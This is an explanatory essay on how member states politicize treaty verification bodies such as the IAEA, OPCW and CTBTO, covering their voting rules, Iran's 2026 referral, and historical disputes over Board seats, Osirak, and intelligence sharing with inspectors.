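# Politicization of Treaty Verification Bodies by Their Member States

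## What verification bodies do and how members can steer them

A verification body is an international organization that checks whether states comply with a treaty. Three of them deal with nuclear and chemical weapons: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), also in Vienna. Their inspectors, chemists and seismologists gather evidence that governments use to decide whether another government has cheated.

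The states that a verification body inspects also run it. They sit on its council, fund its budget, supply its staff and choose its head. Politicization is the use of the body's findings, staff, money or votes to serve a member's ends rather than the treaty's. Governments also use the word as an accusation, often against findings that hurt them, so the charge needs evidence. Politicization now matters beyond arms control, because several proposals for an international body to verify rules on advanced AI use the IAEA as a model.

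### Three bodies compared

A verification body's permanent staff, including its inspectors, form its secretariat, which is led by a director-general or, at the CTBTO, an executive secretary. Governing organs, which are meetings of member states, oversee the secretariat and make the body's decisions. The secretariat produces technical findings, which state what the evidence shows. Only a governing organ, where diplomats vote, can make a non-compliance finding, which is a formal decision that a state has broken its obligations.

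The IAEA was founded in 1957. It promotes nuclear power and nuclear medicine, and it runs safeguards, which are accounting, inspections and other checks that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* puts its staff at about 2,500 and its Board of Governors at 35 seats. Under the IAEA's Statute, the member states elect 22 governors. The outgoing Board designates the other 13 from the states most advanced in nuclear technology, so the leading nuclear powers can stay on the Board without winning an election. The IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* projects total resources of €759 million for 2026, which is well above the regular budget and funds other work besides verification.

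The OPCW implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned chemical weapons since it took effect in 1997. Its inspectors oversee the destruction of stockpiles, visit chemical plants and investigate alleged attacks. The OPCW (2025) budget decision provides for 210 industry inspections in 2026. Under *Article VIII* of the convention, an Executive Council of 41 states, elected for two-year terms, supervises the secretariat. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported that the Swiss diplomat Sabrina Dallafior took over as director-general in July 2026.

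The CTBTO is unusual because its treaty, which bans nuclear test explosions, has not entered into force. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and had 178 ratifications by September 2025, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation (2025). But it cannot take effect until 44 particular states ratify it, and AP listed nine holdouts in April 2026. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The CTBTO, based in Vienna, is therefore still a preparatory commission with a provisional secretariat. It already operates the International Monitoring System (IMS), a worldwide network of seismic, infrasound, hydroacoustic and radionuclide stations. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 certified stations out of a planned 321. The signatories receive the data and judge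 for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test.

| | IAEA | OPCW | CTBTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Its own Statute (1957); safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, not in force |
| Members | 181 | 193 | 187 signatories |
| Governing organs | General Conference of all members; Board of 35 | Conference of all members; Executive Council of 41 | One plenary of all signatories |
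| Votes on substance | Board: majority of those voting, two-thirds on the budget | Conference: two-thirds of those voting; Council: two-thirds of all its members | Consensus, with a two-thirds vote in reserve |
| Head | Rafael Grossi, since 2019; four-year terms, no limit on renewal in the Statute | Sabrina Dallafior; four years, renewable once | Robert Floyd, in a second term through 2029 |
| Regular budget, 2026 | €442.1 million | €82.9 million | $80.6 million plus €58.7 million |
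| Figures from | CNN; IAEA | TASS; OPCW | CTBTO; CTBTO |

Decisions of substance in the OPCW Executive Council need the votes of two-thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against, and 14 states can block a decision. This gives some weight to a complaint by Russia's envoy Vladimir Tarabrin, quoted in TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc*, that states sharing military interests would hold over a third of the seats after the November 2026 election.

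A member can demand a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council, or 31 members, vote to stop it, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council* page. Voting on any decision is meant to be a last resort. The Council has mostly worked by consensus, and the OPCW says the chair of the full Conference must wait 24 hours and look for a compromise before calling a vote.

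### From declaration to Security Council: Iran in 2026

Iran's case went through most of the steps between evidence and consequence. A safeguards case starts either with an allegation or, as here, with a declaration. The state decides what to report about its nuclear material, and inspectors check the report against what they find. Before June 2025 the IAEA calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the AFP dispatch reposted in nuclear-news' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). A bomb needs uranium enriched to about 90 percent.

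In practice, the inspected state decides whether inspectors get in, even though the IAEA's Statute gives them access "at all times" to the places and data they need. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts that Iran later let inspectors into undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power reactor but kept them out of the bombed ones. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, said the strikes had made safe access to those sites materially impossible.

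Inspectors who gain access to a site can take samples. IAEA staff wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for uranium particles, whose mix of isotopes reveals enrichment. The OPCW sends its samples to national laboratories that it has approved, called designated laboratories. The secretariat chooses what to sample and where to send it, and it alone decides how the resulting report is worded. Inspectors took no samples at the bombed Iranian sites, so the IAEA secretariat's technical finding of 1 September 2026 was that it could not verify the status of the facilities or of the material in them.

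Under the Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board then decides whether non-compliance has occurred and, if so, reports it to the UN Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association, the Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2026 and voted on 9 September to refer the matter, by 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight states abstaining. The resolution asked Iran to restore access so that the agency could give assurance that nothing had been diverted. It did not find that Iran was building a weapon. The 23 votes in favour were one short of two-thirds of the 35-seat Board, the majority the OPCW Council requires, so the same resolution would have failed there.

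The Security Council, where five states hold vetoes, decides whether to act on a referral. After the Board referred Iran in 2006, the Council passed a series of sanctions resolutions. In 2026 the Arms Control Association judged action unlikely, with Russia and China both opposed. At a Council meeting on 27 October, Grossi asked Iran for access. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reported him saying on 18 November that inspectors still had neither access to the affected facilities nor information about them.

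The process for chemical weapons is similar but has more steps inside the organization. According to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, the Conference can suspend a violator's rights on the Council's recommendation or recommend that members take collective measures. The Conference must bring particularly grave cases to the United Nations, and Article VIII also lets the Council do so directly when a grave case is urgent.

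### Three things that go by the name of politicization

On the day of the Board's vote, Russia, China and Iran said that the referral "risks politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". People who say this may mean any of three things, and each requires different evidence.

One form of politicization is changing a secretariat's technical findings for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Drafts that differ from the published text would help to show this, as would omitted laboratory results, messages from a government to the staff, or testimony from the analysts. A difference between drafts is not enough, because reviewers often change drafts for good reasons. The case becomes strong when nobody can give a technical reason for the change and an independent analyst, working from the same data, reaches the original result.

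A governing organ can also act selectively on a secretariat's accurate findings, punishing one state for conduct it overlooks in another. Showing this requires comparing states with similar breaches, examining how each governor voted on each of them, and checking that differences in seriousness or cooperation don't explain the gap. Iran's UN envoy Amir Saeid Iravani made this sort of charge in October 2026, according to the AFP dispatch, when he spoke of a double standard that shielded the states that had bombed his country.

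States can also allege bias to discredit an unwelcome finding. Signs of this are that the accuser never identifies an error, withholds the access or data that would settle the point, or praised the same body when its findings were convenient. These signs are reasons to doubt the accuser's good faith, but the allegation may still be true.

The record of the September 2026 dispute does not support the idea that the report was doctored. Najafi agreed with its central fact, that inspectors could not enter the bombed sites, and blamed the bombing. The parties disagreed about what the Board should do in response, which is a dispute about selectivity and law.

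### Five levers

Members have five means of steering a verification body: its mandate, its leadership, its money, its information and its votes.

Member states write a verification body's mandate. In June 2018, OPCW members voted to add attribution, which means naming who carried out a prohibited act, as distinct from establishing that it happened. That vote allowed the creation of the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), which names those behind chemical attacks in Syria. Members also choose the leadership and can dismiss it, as they did with the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani, in 2002. They control the money through assessed contributions, each member's compulsory share of the budget, which a state can pay late or not at all, and through voluntary gifts, which a state can direct to the work it favors. Much of what a secretariat knows about hidden sites comes from national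 technical means, a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence, and the state decides what to share. Members also vote on the body's decisions, and their representatives follow instructions from their governments. US law, as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Actions and Votes of Representatives*, requires American representatives at the IAEA to vote as the President instructs.

Most of this is lawful, and much of it is ordinary government business. A late payment may come from a slow finance ministry, but it does damage whatever the motive, because money that arrives after the year has ended can't pay for that year's inspections. The OPCW's budget decision called on 32 states in arrears to pay, and it left the organization's Syria mission to rely mainly on voluntary contributions. At the CTBTO, the share of dollar dues collected by the end of the year fell from 95.4 percent in 2024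 to 84.3 percent in 2025. In a statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the European Union urged all signatories to settle their debts and expressed concern about the effect of a frozen budget. The penalty for not paying is mild. A member of the IAEA or the OPCW loses its vote once it owes two full years of contributions, so a state can keep its debt just below that limit and continue voting.

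Member states keep leverage over a director-general after appointing him. In November 2026 Grossi was running for UN secretary-general, a post that any permanent member of the Security Council can deny him. Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN's top job* (2026) reported that he came second in a straw poll of the Council and cited analysts who doubted that China or Russia would support someone so close to Washington. Iran accuses him of partisanship. The candidacy gives him a reason to please certain governments, but it isn't evidence that he changed a finding to do so. Anyone claiming that he did would need the kind of proof described above for altered findings.

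### Why states delegate, and what control costs them

States set up independent inspectors but keep many ways to pressure them, which political scientists treat as a problem of delegation. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (1998) that states use such organizations because they centralize work and act with some independence. Independence makes an inspector's information valuable because third countries discount an announcement by the United States that Iran has cheated, or by Russia that it hasn't. A body independent of both can persuade governments that distrust them.

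When states delegate authority, the agent may act against their wishes. In *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006), Darren Hawkins, David Lake, Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney described delegation as a conditional grant of authority and listed the controls that states keep: detailed rules, reporting duties, careful selection of staff, checks by other organs, and sanctions such as budget cuts. These controls closely resemble the five levers. Each protects members against a careless or overreaching secretariat, but also gives outsiders a reason to suspect that the secretariat reports what members want. That suspicion can reduce the value of its findings even if no member ever uses the controls.

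One article of the IAEA's Statute bars staff from taking instructions from any outside source and commits members not to seek to influence them. The same article makes the Director General "subject to the control of the Board of Governors", all of whose members are governments.

*The Value of Biased Information* (Calvert, 1985) shows, however, that a decision-maker can learn more from an adviser with a known bias than from a neutral one, because the adviser's rare advice against that bias is so informative. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50 percent chance that a treaty member has violated its obligations, and a hostile rival reports on it. The rival alleges a violation 95 percent of the time when there is one and 60 percent of the time when there isn't. By Bayes' rule, an allegation raises the probability of a violation only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61 percent. If the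 rival instead reports no violation, the probability drops to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 11 percent.

The result depends on everyone knowing which way the source leans, and members of a verification body often disagree about that. A government that thinks the IAEA serves Washington will be persuaded when the agency clears Iran but not when it reports a breach. A government that thinks the secretariat is too timid with states it needs for access will be persuaded by a reported breach but not by a clearance. The same technical finding can therefore be strong evidence to one government and worthless to another.

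## The IAEA's first political disputes, 1957 to 1990

Governments began arguing over seats on the IAEA's Board before the agency existed. Twelve states negotiated the draft Statute in Washington in 1956. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the argument through the agency's archives. India warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and produce "in the atomic age a colonial situation". Israel complained that no other major international organization chose its governing body by such a tortuous method. The method survived with changes and shaped the dispute over South Africa that began in the 1970s. Another dispute, over Israel, led the United States to suspend its participation in the agency for several months.

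### Who sits on the Board

Under Article VI of the Statute, the outgoing Board fills the 13 designated seats each year in two steps. It first names the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy including the production of ..." (chiefly uranium). It then designates the most advanced member from each of eight regions that has no member among the ten: North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East. Latin America, Africa, and South East Asia and the Pacific each get a seat this way.

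The General Conference elects the other 22 Board members for two-year terms. Latin America has five of these seats, Western Europe and Africa have four each, Eastern Europe has three, the Middle East and South Asia region has two, the Far East has one, and the South East Asia and Pacific region has one. The remaining two can go to countries in Africa or the Asian and Pacific regions. North America has no elected seats because the United States and Canada both hold designated ones.

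Elected members must step down from the Board when their terms end, but designated members can return every year, and the states already on the Board decide which states count as most advanced. In 1969 the American delegate spoke openly of "11 de facto permanent members".

| Board | Designated | Elected | Total | Share of IAEA members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 13 | 10 | 23 | 38% of 60 |
| 1963 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 33% of 75 |
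| 1973 | 12 | 22 | 34 | 33% of 103 |
| Since 1984 | 13 | 22 | 35 | 19% of today's 181 |
| 1999 amendment, not in force | 18 | 25 | 43 | 24% of today's 181 |

Other states compete for Board seats through regional groups, and each group watches how many seats the others get. When African and Arab states asked in 1956 for a guaranteed second elected seat, Mexico said that Latin America would then want a matching amendment. In 1961 the General Conference approved two more elected seats to improve African and Middle Eastern representation, but at the same session it again failed to elect an African candidate. The Board responded by inviting Ghana and Tunisia to attend without a vote, which a few governors called second-class membership. The Soviet Union blamed an "automatic voting majority" of Western states and their allies, and wanted the seats split evenly among socialist, capitalist and neutral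 countries.

States that expected to be heavily inspected pushed for the next enlargement. According to David Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, West Germany and Italy foresaw that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would put their whole nuclear industries under safeguards, and each argued that this burden entitled it to a permanent seat. The General Conference approved Italy's formula in 1970 by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions. Fischer is a useful but involved source. He was a South African who helped negotiate the agency's Statute, ran its external relations until 1981 and then advised its director general. The agency published his book for its fortieth anniversary, though the judgements in it are his own.

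From 1977, African and Asian states pressed for more elected seats on the Board. Pakistan calculated that a country in their regions waited more than nine years for a turn, compared with less than six elsewhere. They gained nothing for seven years, but in 1984 the Board agreed, "unanimously and even without any discussion", to add a designated seat for China. China took the seat that year, although the IAEA's *Statute* dates the amendment that created it to 28 December 1989.

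In 1985 Belgium's delegate explained that larger reforms kept failing because no revision had a chance unless it preserved the "blocking third", enough votes to stop any decision that needs a two-thirds majority. Such a minority had blocked candidates for director general in 1981. Western states backed a West German official and most developing countries backed Domingo Siazon of the Philippines, but the Soviet Union wanted neither and, with its allies, kept both below two-thirds through numerous ballots. The Board finally settled on Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat whose name came forward after the United States had sounded out his government.

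An amendment that the General Conference adopted in 1999 would expand the Board to 43 seats, but it has still not entered into force in 2026. Besides the usual ratifications, 90 percent of those voting in both the Board and the General Conference must approve a list assigning every member to a region. A state without a region can't sit on the Board. Arab governments said in 1998 that they would not accept Israel in the Middle East and South Asia group before a comprehensive peace.

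### South Africa loses its seat

South Africa sat on the first Board in 1957 as the most advanced member from what was then a single region, Africa and the Middle East. Fischer writes that it proposed the 1961 enlargement partly to show solidarity with other Africans and so protect its seat. Geography also protected the seat, because the only credible alternative in the region was Israel, which Arab members would never have accepted. The 1970 amendment grouped the Middle East with South Asia but left Egypt in Africa, where it could challenge South Africa for the designated seat. South Africa anticipated this and opposed the amendment.

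In September 1976 the General Conference, meeting in Rio de Janeiro, asked the Board to review South Africa's customary designation. In June 1977 the Board voted by 19 to 13, with one abstention, to designate Egypt instead.

The decision is hard to defend under the Statute's criterion. Egypt had a very modest nuclear programme and produced no uranium. In 1962, when Argentina and Brazil each claimed to be Latin America's most advanced member, the Board appointed three experts to examine the evidence. The experts could not determine which was more advanced, and the two countries agreed to take turns. The Board held no such inquiry in 1977. Fischer calls the result "a patently political decision" and thinks revulsion against apartheid had made it inevitable.

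The General Conference went further in New Delhi in December 1979, when it rejected the South African delegation's credentials, the documents that show who may speak for a government at a meeting. This shut the delegation out of that session, but South Africa remained a member of the agency. Fischer records the decision but gives no vote count.

African states then sought to suspend South Africa's rights of membership altogether. Suspension needs a two-thirds majority in the General Conference, and in June 1987 the Board had to decide whether to recommend it. The governors first ruled, over Western objections, that a simple majority of the Board would be enough. They then approved the recommendation by 22 to 12, with one abstention. It would have failed under a two-thirds rule, because the 12 opponents cast more than a third of the votes.

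The General Conference never carried out the suspension. South Africa hinted in 1987 that it might join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Conference put off its decision, then did so again in 1989 and 1990. South Africa joined in July 1991. It recovered its designated seat on the Board in 1995, after the end of apartheid and with Egypt's agreement. According to SAnews, its ambassador chaired the Board from 2016, the first time South Africa had held the chair since 1959.

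### Osirak and the American walkout

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak (Tamuz 1), a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the reactor was under IAEA safeguards. Israel had long suspected that Iraq meant to use it to make material for nuclear weapons.

The Board met from 9 to 12 June, condemned the attack and asked the General Conference to consider suspending Israel's rights of membership. The UN Security Council also condemned the raid that month, and called on Israel to compensate Iraq and place all its nuclear activities under safeguards. In September the General Conference cut off technical assistance to Israel. It also decided to consider suspending Israel at its 1982 session if Israel had not complied with the Security Council's resolution by then. Israel was unlikely to comply, since doing so would have meant giving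 up the nuclear arsenal that most governments assumed it had.

By September 1982 Israel had occupied southern Lebanon, and feeling against it had hardened. Both houses of the US Congress had passed a resolution calling for the United States to boycott any UN body that suspended Israel or rejected its credentials, and to withhold its regular contribution until the body reversed its decision.

When the Arab delegations found that they couldn't get the two-thirds majority needed to suspend Israel, they turned at the last moment to its credentials, which a simple majority could reject. Iraq proposed amending the routine resolution approving every delegation's credentials to exclude Israel's. The roll-call vote was a tie, and Siazon, who was presiding, announced that the amendment had failed.

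Iraq asked for the list of votes. After the secretary read it out, Madagascar's delegate said that he had been present, that his country was missing from the list and that he wished to vote in favour. Some delegates said he had not been in the room. The agency's chief legal officer advised that Madagascar was entitled to have its position counted, and Siazon accepted the vote. The United States appealed the ruling and lost by three votes. The amendment then passed by one vote, and the amended resolution by two. Fischer gives these margins but not the vote totals, and considers the legal advice "certainly questionable".

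The American and British delegations walked out, and most other Western delegations followed. Before leaving, the American delegate announced that the United States would reassess its support for the agency and its participation in it. A senior member of the US mission later told Fischer that the delegation's original instructions had not called for withdrawal. He said that the Israeli delegates learned this on the last morning and said they would contact their embassy in Washington, and that new instructions arrived within hours. This is one official's recollection, but it is consistent with how quickly the US position changed.

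The rejection of Israel's credentials applied only to the 1982 session, which ended within an hour of the walkout. Israel could then take part in the agency as before, but the United States, the agency's largest contributor, had suspended its involvement in all agency activities.

Blix had to bring the Americans back without asking the Conference to undo its vote. On 14 October he wrote to all governors about "the factual and legal situation" and affirmed that Israel remained a fully participating member. American officials and the secretariat, with help from the Soviet Union and many other delegations, negotiated a statement for Blix to read to the Board. At the February 1983 meeting he referred to his letter and welcomed the American decision to resume participation. Fischer mentions no further concession. Congress had demanded a reversal, but there was little left to reverse because the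 rejection had lapsed by itself.

### What the disputes damaged

These votes decided who could sit, speak or receive assistance. None concerned whether a state had diverted nuclear material, as the Board's later votes on Iran did. Fischer reports no case in which the disputes led the secretariat to change a technical finding. His silence is weak evidence that there was none, because he was a senior agency official. The circumstances also suggest there was none, because the secretariat had no safeguards findings to make about the most important plants in Israel and South Africa, which neither country had placed under inspection.

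Taiwan is a better test because inspectors were already working there when its government lost its IAEA membership over a question unrelated to safeguards. In December 1971 the Board followed the UN General Assembly and recognized the People's Republic as the government entitled to represent China. The agency ended its technical projects and research support in Taiwan the next year. Inspections continued because every interested government wanted them to. Beijing tacitly assented, and an informal understanding brought all of Taiwan's nuclear material under an older agreement.

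Safeguards failed badly in this period. After 1991, investigators found that Iraq had long been running undeclared nuclear plants. Fischer attributes the failure to a system that concentrated on accounting for the material that states had declared, a defect that would have existed whoever sat on the Board.

The IAEA's funding was at greater risk. The United States was the largest contributor to the regular budget and to technical assistance, and Fischer thinks its permanent withdrawal would have been the most severe harm any member could do to the agency. The immediate damage was small, partly because the walkout came late in the year. But the walkout showed other governments that a large contributor could make its funding depend on a vote about an ally. Unlike the later arrears at the OPCW, this form of pressure was openly declared.

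The record also supports a charge of selectivity. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. India held a designated seat on the Board at the time. At the Board's June meeting every other governor who spoke expressed concern, but nobody suggested condemning India. Like Israel and South Africa, India was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it maintained that it had broken no agreement, which Canada disputed. India had neither bombed an inspected reactor, as Israel did, nor practised apartheid, as South Africa did. These differences explain the unequal treatment, but apartheid is not a matter of nuclear technology, the only criterion in the rule on designated seats.

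### Could the members have kept these fights out?

One view is that the disputes were extraneous because racial policy in South Africa and the occupation of Lebanon were matters for the United Nations, and that pursuing them in Vienna wasted the Board's time and endangered the IAEA's largest source of funds. Several Western governments made a practical version of this argument in the late 1980s, when they were pressing South Africa to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and said that suspending it would undermine the effort. Later events are consistent with their argument. The Conference did not suspend South Africa, which joined the treaty and then gave inspectors more access than its agreement required, including the operating records of an enrichment plant that had never been under safeguards. But the threat of suspension may also have helped persuade South Africa to join, and the change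 of policy in Pretoria may have mattered more than either the threat or the Conference's restraint. Fischer's account does not settle which explanation is correct.

The opposing view is that an organization of governments can't exclude such conflicts, and that some of them belonged at the IAEA. The Osirak dispute plainly did, because Iraq had accepted inspections and another member had bombed the inspected plant. Blix's predecessor Sigvard Eklund and the Board both treated the raid as an attack on safeguards. African governments also had a nuclear reason to distrust South Africa. Many Western governments had tended to doubt that it had built nuclear weapons, but in 1993 its president disclosed that it had built six warheads from 1979 onwards. The 1977 vote didn't cause that programme, since South Africa had been enriching uranium since the mid-1970s.

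There was also no neutral formula for dividing the seats among the regions. In 1988 a working group compared six methods, including population, nuclear power development and contributions to the budget. According to Mayhew, the group concluded that the comparison showed "the futility of adopting any single factor". Governments had to bargain because each method favoured some regions over others.

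The second view is more convincing about the seats and Osirak. The rejection of Israel's credentials is harder to excuse, because it let a simple majority achieve part of what the Statute requires a two-thirds majority to do. The members could have prevented this without pretending to be apolitical, by checking only whether the right authority had issued the credentials.

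## Inspectors and borrowed intelligence, 1991 to 2011

Inspectors checking a declaration know which buildings to visit, but to find the plants Iraq had not declared, they would have had to search the whole country. In 1991 the IAEA had no satellites, informants or intercepts of its own, while a few governments had all three. After the Gulf War the agency began using intelligence from those governments, which gave the governments a new way to influence where inspectors looked.

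### What a supplier of intelligence gains

Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, describes inspectors and intelligence agencies as complementary. An intelligence agency can detect early signs of a secret programme, but it can't enter the suspected building, and other governments may not believe its claims. Inspectors can enter under a treaty and confirm or disprove the suspicion. Acton concludes that sharing information is critical to effective verification, although it carries risks for both.

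Members could in theory give a verification body its own intelligence service. *Secrets in Global Governance*, by the political scientists Carnegie and Carson, explains that they rarely do because they regard spying as part of their sovereignty, fear that the body would use its new powers against them, and balk at the cost.

The body therefore takes what governments offer. The supplying government chooses which state to accuse and when to share its intelligence, and it withholds whatever would embarrass itself or an ally. It also decides how much detail to release. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, notes that a state will degrade its photographs before giving them to the IAEA, which makes them harder to authenticate. Withholding is the hardest of these choices for others to detect. In 1978, according to Carnegie and Carson, the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it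 about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognized that publicity would help other countries stop the programme, but they kept quiet.

### Satellite images of Yongbyon

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. Inspectors took samples at its unfinished reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. The isotopes in the waste pointed to undeclared plutonium, and the analyses suggested that North Korea had reprocessed fuel several times. In a statement to the Security Council published by the IAEA (1993), Blix compared the declared plutonium and waste to "two gloves which don't match". Inspectors could not tell from the samples whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

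The inspectors needed to find more waste, which is much harder to hide than plutonium. By Blix's figures, a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. In September 1992 agency officials visited two suspected sites. They ruled out one as unrelated to nuclear work. At the other they saw a one-storey building with military equipment inside. American satellite images taken during its construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. Later images showed that North Korea had covered a third location with earth, erased the road to it and planted trees. Its layout resembled a waste site the agency knew from Tuwaitha, near Baghdad.

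In February 1993 the secretariat showed the images to the Board in a closed session. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from PNNL, an American national laboratory, a former agency official recalled that governors had never before sat through such a presentation about one state. The governors agreed without a vote to call for access to the two remaining sites.

North Korea objected that the agency had used information from a third party. The *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records the secretariat's reply that its own samples had cast doubt on North Korea's declaration, so it could not ignore information about the sites. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accused some secretariat officials of joining a hostile country's plot.

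The accusation is weak, although the images did come from a hostile country. The suspicion had begun with the agency's own laboratory results, and its officials had already discarded one suspected site. North Korea could have tested the claim by letting the agency take samples beneath the building. The Board's decision of 1 April also stayed within the evidence. The Board found North Korea in non-compliance for refusing access, and found that the agency could not verify that nothing had been diverted. Seven months later the Los Angeles Times (1993) quoted Blix as stressing that the agency "has not asserted" that North Korea was diverting material for weapons.

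### UNSCOM and American eavesdropping

In April 1991 the Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with its nuclear programme. UNSCOM borrowed most of what it needed from governments, which seconded inspectors and went on paying them. The United States also flew U-2 spy planes for it. Because Iraq kept moving documents and equipment ahead of inspections, UNSCOM teams began carrying radio scanners in 1996 to record the communications of the units they believed were responsible. UNSCOM could not decode and translate the recordings alone, so it relied on the intelligence services of member states.

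In January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that UNSCOM's eavesdropping in Iraq had also served American aims. The security units that hid weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so recordings of their communications could help a government that wanted to overthrow him. In March the Post's Barton Gellman reported that American intelligence had also hidden equipment in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system and used it to intercept Iraqi military communications without telling UNSCOM. American officials acknowledged helping UNSCOM listen for signs of concealment but denied using it to undermine the Iraqi government. Much of the reporting relied on unnamed officials, but Scott Ritter, an American who had run some of the interception work for UNSCOM before resigning in 1998, publicly confirmed parts of it.

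Iraq had called the inspectors spies for years, and in that time it also concealed a biological weapons programme that it admitted only in 1995. It made the charge in bad faith, but the charge was partly true. No evidence has emerged that the eavesdropping changed UNSCOM's technical findings, but reports of it destroyed what support UNSCOM had left among governments opposed to American policy. The inspectors had already left Iraq by then. A photograph caption in *What Iran Should Learn from Iraq's Escalation Playbook in the 1990s* (Menton, 2024) records that they evacuated Baghdad on 16 December 1998, after their chief, Richard Butler, warned that Iraq was not cooperating. American and British bombing began that night, and UNSCOM never returned.

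### The redesign

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its inspectors were employed and paid by the UN, not by their home governments. Its budget came from a small share of Iraq's oil revenue, which the UN already controlled under sanctions, so it did not depend on voluntary contributions. Blix, who had left the IAEA in 1997, became head of UNMOVIC in 2000. He let governments pass intelligence to a designated officer, who could ask questions about it, but UNMOVIC would not collect intelligence for any government in return.

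Critics in Washington complained that under the new rules Blix had passed over experienced UNSCOM inspectors in favour of newcomers who needed training. But UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites between November 2002 and March 2003, and no scandal like UNSCOM's followed. The rules could not prevent governments from spying on UNMOVIC itself. In 2004 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported that intelligence services had monitored Blix's mobile phone while he was in Iraq.

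UNMOVIC had even less control over what it received. In December 2002 Blix publicly urged Britain and the United States to tell him where the weapons were if they were certain. He told the BBC the following June that inspectors had found something at only three of the sites intelligence services had named, and none of it was weapons of mass destruction. In February 2004 the New York Times reported that the CIA had admitted withholding from the UN 21 of the 105 sites it considered most suspicious. This probably did not change what inspectors found, because American search teams discovered no stockpiles after the invasion either. But Washington had assured Congress that it was sharing its best leads, and UNMOVIC had no way to check.

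### The Niger documents

President George W. Bush said in January 2003 that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa. The IAEA had asked in December for the evidence behind an earlier American claim about Niger. It received copies of the documents on 4 February, about four months after they had reached the American embassy in Rome. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor at the IAEA, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic.

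His staff had exposed the forgery largely with an internet search engine. One letter, dated October 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office about a decade earlier. Another, supposedly from Niger's president, cited powers under a constitution that was no longer in force. These simple checks were enough because the agency had the text of the letters, and a summary reporting that Iraq had agreed to buy uranium would have contained none of the errors.

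A US Senate committee found in 2004 that a State Department analyst had already questioned the documents in October 2002, and that the United States had told the IAEA it could not confirm the reports. The British government maintained that it had separate evidence that it could not share with the IAEA because the material came from another country's intelligence service. A British inquiry later judged the government's claim well-founded, but the IAEA was never able to test that evidence as it had tested the documents.

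The agency's correction did not prevent the war. Vice President Dick Cheney said on 16 March that ElBaradei was wrong, and the invasion began within days. The episode did improve the agency's standing. Hibbs partly credits ElBaradei's rejection of the intelligence on Iraq for the Nobel Peace Prize that he and the agency won in 2005.

### Dair Alzour

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Israel had shown the United States photographs of the interior that spring, and both governments believed it was a nuclear reactor built with North Korean help. Neither told the IAEA until April 2008, when American officials briefed the agency and then made the evidence public. By then Syria had cleared the rubble and put up a new building.

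Inspectors visited in June 2008 and found particles of processed uranium. Syria said the uranium came from Israeli missiles, an explanation the agency considered unlikely. Syria also refused further visits to the site. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor, and the Board found Syria in non-compliance the next month. With an earlier tip, inspectors could have asked to see the reactor itself.

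ElBaradei deplored both the bombing and the delay. The case for secrecy was that Syria would have refused inspectors access, as North Korea had in 1993, and that bombing the reactor after it started up could have spread radioactive material. Bush wrote in his memoir *Decision Points* (2010) that he had preferred diplomacy backed by the threat of force, and that the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had rejected the idea. The secrecy may have served Israel's security, but it also meant that the agency took nearly four years to reach a conclusion about a building it might have inspected intact.

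### Evidence that Iran could not examine

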